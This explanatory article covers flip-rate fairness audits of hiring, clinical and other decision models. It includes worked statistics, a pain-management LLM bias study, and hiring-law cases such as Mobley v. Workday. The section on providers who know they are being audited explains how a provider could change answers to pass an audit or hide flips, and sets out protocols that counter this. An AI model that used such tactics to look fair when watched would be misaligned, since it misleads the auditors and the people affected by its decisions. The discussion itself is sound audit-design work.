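| GPT-4o mini | 79.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 10.6% | 5.3% | 15.3% |

Most errors occur whichever version the model reads. GPT-4o makes fewer of these errors than GPT-5 mini, so it is more accurate even though it flips more often. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that fairness does not track accuracy, and this breakdown shows why a more accurate model need not be fairer. An employer who chose the most accurate of these four models would not get the most consistent one.

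The formula also shows how much accuracy can change when a developer removes flips. GPT-4o mini's accuracy would rise by 5.5 points if it answered both questions in every discordant pair correctly, and fall by the same amount if it answered both incorrectly. A model that gives everyone the same answer never flips, but on these balanced questions it would be right only half the time.

### When less noise improves both

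Reducing randomness, for instance by majority voting, is one way to settle more pairs on the right answer. If the edit has no effect, these are the results of voting over five runs:

| One run is right | Majority of five is right | Flip rate, single runs | Flip rate, majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 40% | 32% | 48% | 43% |

Voting reduces flips in all three rows. It improves accuracy in the first two, where the model is right more often than not, and reduces it in the third, where the model is more often wrong. Voting will usually improve both measures, because a useful model is right more often than wrong on most of the questions where its answers vary. But if the model tends to be wrong on the hard cases from one group, voting will make those mistakes more consistent.

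### Accuracy against biased labels

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Kusner and colleagues developed counterfactual fairness partly because training data often contain biased past decisions. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model can look more accurate because it copies the bias.

For example, suppose a company trains a model on supervisors' ratings to predict which employees are good at their jobs. Half the employees are women. Among employees with the same file, 60% of both the men and the women are good, but supervisors wrongly rate a quarter of the good women as poor. As a result, 60% of the men but only 45% of the women are rated good. A model given each employee's sex will predict "good" for the men and "poor" for the women. A model without that information will predict "good" for everyone, because 52.5% of all the ratings are good.

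| Model | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 57.5% | 50% |
| Ignores sex | 52.5% | 60% |

Removing the flips raises actual accuracy by ten points, although accuracy measured against the supervisors' records falls by five. The derivation at the start is still correct, but its m₁ and m₀ are averages of what the supervisors recorded.

Some measured losses in accuracy are real. A given haemoglobin level means something different in men and women, so a model that ignored sex would make more mistakes about anaemia. The flip rate and the measured accuracy would be the same whether the difference between groups was real or came from the people who wrote the labels, so the developer has to find out how the labels were made.

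A developer can test human-written labels in the same way as the model. In the contact-centre task, one set of annotators could label the original transcripts while another set labelled versions with a different name. If the two sets disagreed more often than two sets reading identical transcripts, the names would be influencing the labels too. If the extra disagreements mostly went against one group, sharing that bias would raise a model's measured accuracy.

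## Designing and reporting an audit based on flip rates

An auditor can measure a flip rate without a model's code, its training data or anyone's real race or sex. But the company that runs the model still has to make several things possible:

- The auditor can submit edited cases, often thousands of them, and read every decision.
- The auditor can run the same case more than once. Otherwise there is no instability floor to compare the flips with.
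- The test uses the same prompt, temperature, cut-off and hosting as the deployed system.
- The model stays the same throughout the test, or the company says when it changed.
- The auditor can save every request and every complete answer, so that other people can recount the flips.

It is often hard to tell whether a hosted language model has changed. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 requests to one model through Groq, they received 48 different system fingerprints, which are codes for the configuration that produced an answer. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so the researchers advise measuring the floor again whenever the service may have changed.

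Conventional classifiers are usually easier to audit. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics, the vendor in their hiring study, to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models. They got results for 939 applicants. The rest were missing because the vendor had changed its infrastructure over the years.

Testing a model on its own can also give a misleading picture of the product. A hospital would normally add other software, such as a check on each drug order. That software might stop a flip before it reached a patient, or it might introduce new flips.

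### The order of work

The steps below extend a four-step procedure that Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend:

1. Write down which decision counts, which words the edit changes, and which cases to leave out because the attribute is relevant to them. Choose the main comparison at this stage too.
2. Collect the cases, and choose several names for each group.
3. Run both versions of every case several times, in random order, and record the time of each run.
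4. For each type of decision, calculate how often two runs of the same version disagree. Do this for both versions and average the two floors.
5. Test whether more flips go against the group than in its favour, using the McNemar test on one run of each version.
6. Publish the counts as well as the rates.

Measuring the floor takes fairly few model calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 cases ten times each, which took 800 calls because their system makes five per case. Running the edited version of each case ten times as well would double that.

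Here is what the results might look like for an invented audit of a hiring model, with one pair for each of 1,000 applications:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Flips against women | 70 |
| Flips in favour of women | 40 |
| Flip rate | 11.0% |
| Average floor of the two versions | 9.5% |
| Signed difference (95% interval) | 3.0 points (1.0 to 5.0) |
| McNemar test | p = 0.006 |

The counts show that women lost 30 more approvals than they gained. A report that gave only the flip rate and the floor would make the model look nearly unbiased, because the flip rate is only slightly above the floor.

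The interval in the table is valid because every pair comes from a different application. If the auditor had tried ten pairs of names on each of 100 applications, pairs from the same application would not be independent. The auditor would then need to average the results within each application and calculate the interval from the 100 averages. One common method, the bootstrap, draws 100 applications at random with replacement, recalculates the signed difference, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the difference varies.

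### How many cases to test

Bellibatlu and colleagues plan for 25 discordant pairs. If the edit has no effect, the flip rate equals the floor, so the number of cases needed is

N = 25 / floor.

At their main model's overall floor of 8.7%, this means testing about 290 cases. For moving a patient to intensive care, where the floor was 2.2%, it means testing about 1,130. They warn against planning from a floor measured on only a few cases. Their first four cases had a floor of 13.6%, which would have meant testing only 184.

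The target of 25 discordant pairs is described as illustrative, and is enough to detect only a lopsided split. With 25 pairs, the McNemar test gives p below 5% only if at least 18 go the same way. If 80% of a model's flips go against a group, the audit will detect the imbalance about nine times in ten. If 70% do, it will miss the imbalance about half the time.

It is better to start from the smallest signed difference worth finding, d. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly

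N = 7.84 × (flip rate − d²) / d².

| Flip rate | Cases for 25 discordant pairs | Cases to detect 2 points | Cases to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 290 | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 2.2% | 1,130 | 420 | 1,700 |

When a model has a low flip rate, an audit needs more cases to produce 25 flips but fewer to detect a signed difference of a given size, because fewer random flips obscure it.

Finding no flips in 300 independent pairs is still consistent with a true flip rate of about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would produce no flips about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1% flip rate would mean 10,000 changed decisions among a million applicants.

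### Why a 5% pass mark misleads

If a regulator failed every model with a flip rate above 5%, five of the six models Bellibatlu and colleagues tested would fail even with no edits to the inputs, because their floors ranged from 6.7% to 23.7%. A model that flipped 4% of its decisions, always against women, would pass.

The result also depends on how many borderline cases the auditor includes, so adding easy applications could turn a fail into a pass.

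A regulator could instead limit the signed difference by choosing a margin, such as two percentage points either way, and requiring evidence that the true difference lies within it. This is called an equivalence test. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is below +2 points and the other for whether it is above −2. At the 5% level, a model passes both when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between these limits.

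Showing equivalence is a stricter requirement than finding no significant bias. Suppose that 15 of 300 pairs flip against a group and 12 flip in its favour. The McNemar test finds no significant difference, with p about 0.7. But the 90% interval for the signed difference runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points, so the audit shows equivalence within five points but not within two. With a flip rate of 9% and no true difference, the auditor would need about 1,900 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points. A smaller audit is more likely to find no significant bias, but less likely to show equivalence.

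Someone has to choose the margin, since statistics can't determine it. A margin of two percentage points allows a group to lose up to 20,000 approvals per million applications. The regulator should set the margin separately for each type of decision, because two points matter more for intensive care than for a follow-up phone call.

### The pain-management audit

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* follows most of this procedure. Its first experiment gave four small models six invented cases, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case had a male and a female version for each of four races, with the patient's identity either stated or signalled only by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

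The second experiment, in November 2026, added 50 cases written by a clinician, from the public dataset Q-Pain. For these cases, the models also decided whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two configurations. This produced 58,080 answers, and the paid calls cost about $15.

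In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. Copied ratings can't show whether a model is biased in judging pain, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior, such as pacing the room.

#### Paired seeds

Young and Matthews compared each patient with a White man on the same case, using the same random seed where the service allowed it. Sharing a seed removes some noise, but it makes comparison with the floor misleading, because the floor is measured with different seeds. When race and sex were stated, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7% of the same-seed pairs. Its floor, measured by running an identical prompt with two different seeds, was 17.9%. Compared directly, these rates would suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. Young and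 Matthews therefore also compared different patients with different seeds and got 19.3%, close to the floor.

Pairing seeds gave no clear benefit in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted seeds. Those 11 included every configuration with reasoning switched on or set to high effort, which makes the answers much longer. An auditor shouldn't rely on paired seeds to make up for a small sample.

#### Sensitivity with six cases

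Young and Matthews also calculated the minimum detectable difference, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. In the first experiment, it was 4 to 14 percentage points for strong opioids. But that calculation treated the 30 or 60 pairs per identity as independent, even though they came from only six cases. With the case as the unit of analysis, the 95% intervals extended as far as −25 and +20 points.

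Six cases were also too few to show a statistically significant difference. Each case's average difference can be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p is 2/64, or 3.1%. The researchers compared seven identities with the White man, and correcting for seven tests requires at least one p below about 0.7%, which takes at least nine cases.

#### Findings

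The second experiment made 1,386 comparisons across both sets of cases. None was significant after correction for all of them, though 25 had p below 0.05 before correction. Six were significant after a weaker correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. So the audit found no sign of the undertreatment of Black patients that doctors' decisions have shown.

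The equivalence tests show how much weight that result can bear. These are the results for the Q-Pain cases:

| Outcome | Margin | Differences shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point out of 10 | 238 of 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 of 238 |
| Offering an opioid | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 |
| Offering an opioid | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| Recommending the high dose | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 |
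| Recommending the high dose | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

The evidence is strong for pain ratings but much weaker for opioids, which matter more to the patient. For half of the high-dose comparisons, a difference of more than five percentage points remains possible. Whether a model offered an opioid was also an insensitive test, because a model that nearly always offers one has little room to favour anyone. Nine of the 17 configurations that read these cases offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time.

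Using two names per group prevented one false finding. In the first experiment, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. On average, the names in the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than he did, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit might have reported a difference specific to his name as a racial one.

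The main weakness is that Young and Matthews did not preregister their hypotheses and finalized them only after seeing the first results. Another weakness is that the clinician's answer in all 50 Q-Pain cases is to offer a low dose, so the audit can't show whether a model gives opioids to some groups when it should refuse.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. On the same Q-Pain cases, the share of answers recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models. A hospital that chose a model only for its low flip rate could end up with one at either extreme.

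### When the provider knows it is being audited

A flip-rate audit assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as customers. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts before the regulators could find them (cited in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*).

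A provider can do something similar with a model, and it doesn't take much. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 49% of women, and the regulator allows a gap of 10 points. The auditor sends 200 applications from each sex. The lender only has to change two of the women's answers from "refuse" to "approve" to pass. In general, the provider must change at least

(true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit.

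Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the audit inside a larger pool:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, say 1,000 men and 1,000 women.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks 400 at random and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one.
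4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

The cryptography prevents the provider from learning which cases the auditor chose, and prevents the auditor from learning anything about the other 1,600. Lookups are also fast, taking about a tenth of a second in tests on a one-gigabyte database.

It does not guarantee that the answers are honest. A provider can still alter answers throughout the pool, and the auditor has to catch this with canaries, which are cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from using the public service. If the provider changes m of n answers and can't recognise the k canaries, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is

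1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If the lender knows which 400 cases will be audited and changes two answers, 20 canaries would catch it about 10% of the time. If the 400 are instead drawn at random from a pool of 2,000 and kept hidden, the lender has to change more answers in case the sample turns out worse than the pool. For a 95% chance of passing, it would have to change about 83 of the 2,000 answers, by an ordinary sampling calculation, and 20 canaries would then catch it about 57% of the time.

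This protection is weaker than the title suggests. The main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass reliably, but it doesn't prove that fewer would fail. For this pool the formula gives 219 changes, far more than the lender needs, and it applies only if the regulator allows a gap of more than 21 points. A lender willing to accept an even chance of failing could change 10 answers, which is the same proportion as two in 400 and just as hard to catch. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, hiding the audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But on a hate-speech dataset whose smallest group made up 8% of the cases, that chance stayed very small even with 50 canaries.

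#### Hiding flips

Godinot and colleagues present the protocol for demographic parity but say it also suits other measures. A flip-rate audit has an extra weakness, because the provider can search the pool for files that differ only in a name and give both the same answer. This removes the flips from every pair, so the provider doesn't need to know which pairs the auditor will check. An auditor can make the pairs harder to find by submitting the two versions weeks apart through ordinary customer accounts, but then a model update between the two submissions could also cause flips.

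Language models also make canaries less reliable. With a floor of 8.7%, an honest provider would give at least one mismatched answer among 20 canaries about 84% of the time. The auditor would have to show that the mismatch rate exceeds the floor, which takes many more canaries.

### When the audit's own conclusion flips

Some researchers use "flip" for a change in an audit's conclusion, which is a different measure because the conclusion can change without any decision about a person changing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits used to compare several ways of training a fairer model and recommend one. The models predicted outcomes such as income and employment from US census survey data.

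Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels during training and checked whether the audit still recommended the same method. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed in 53.8% of comparisons, so the 37.3% figure alone is not strong evidence that missing labels undermine audits.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, as Tomar acknowledges, because the reruns also drew a different sample of the data, while the runs with missing labels used the same rows as the originals. The result shows that missing labels changed the recommendation less often than redoing the whole audit did, but not that they matter less than random variation in training.

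Tomar's results also show that an audit's recommendation can change even when the recommended model stays the same. With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. But two of the fairness methods have no effect without labels, so they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training. The audit broke such ties alphabetically, so it often switched to an identical model with a different name. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell to 43.7%.

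The pain-management audit had a smaller problem of this kind. Between two interim runs of the analysis, one corrected p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 and became significant, although the data behind it hadn't changed. The test used random numbers, and adding another model had changed which ones it drew. Young and Matthews fixed this by giving each comparison its own seed and using 20 times as many random draws.

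Tomar proposes that every audit report disclose nine things, including the methods compared, the rule for choosing between them, how often a rerun changes the result, and which subgroup does worst. Most of these also apply to flip-rate audits. An auditor who says that a model passes should also say how often it would still pass with new names, new cases and new seeds.

### What the law asks for

Bias-audit laws mostly concern selection rates, which an employer can calculate without editing any applications. The best-known is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools and has been enforced since July 2023. According to Tomar, a published audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The audit must also give the source of the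 data and the number of people whose group is unknown, and it may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

An employer can meet these requirements without measuring a flip rate, and a model's decisions may flip often even when its impact ratio is 1.

The law's penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

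The EU's AI Act classifies software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk by default and places duties on both its suppliers and the employers that use it. The Act doesn't set a pass mark for flip rates or selection rates. An edited-pair test could help show that a company has managed the risk of discrimination, but it wouldn't prove compliance.

US federal regulators also look at selection rates. They apply the four-fifths rule to each job and check whether the gap is statistically significant. The future of this approach is uncertain because a 2025 Trump administration executive order called into question disparate impact, the legal theory behind it.

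#### Four million applications

A study presented by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2026 shows how much an audit's result depends on which applications it pools. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and used the results to recommend or reject them. Across all 1,746 positions, it recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which gives a passing impact ratio of 0.90.

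US guidelines judge each job separately, though. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6% of the positions they could test failed for Black applicants and 5.3% failed for Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

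Pooling data across jobs can hide gaps because opposite gaps in different jobs cancel out. New York's official guidance doesn't specify whether to report pooled ratios or a separate ratio for each position, and it allows a vendor to combine data from several employers.

The extent of the problem is uncertain, since only about 40% of applicants gave their race and the data end in 2022. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated it, because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who gave their race.

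A flip-rate audit would have found none of this, because the models scored people on how they played the games and there was no name or race for an auditor to edit.

In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, advises employers to require vendors to report selection rates for each position, and to occasionally move a few randomly chosen rejected applicants forward to see how well they do. The second suggestion would also give an auditor evidence about whether the rejections were right, which a flip test can't provide.

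#### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case about hiring software is still at an early stage. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege discrimination by race, age, sex and disability, and the court hasn't ruled on whether any occurred. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 it ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

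On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's argument that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The court will hear the class-action request on 9 March 2027.

Earlier rulings already affect what an auditor could test. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the applicants can sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only over what its own AI does, not criteria an employer chose. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers.

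A flip test wouldn't need that data. One of the disputed tools compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. An auditor with access could change the graduation year on a CV, a clue to the applicant's age, and see whether the rating changed. But Workday says that two companies built the three disputed tools and that each employer switches them on and configures them separately. A result for one tool at one employer would therefore be weak evidence about other tools or employers. The proposed classes also cover six years of applications, so unless Workday has kept old versions of the software, an auditor can test only the current version.
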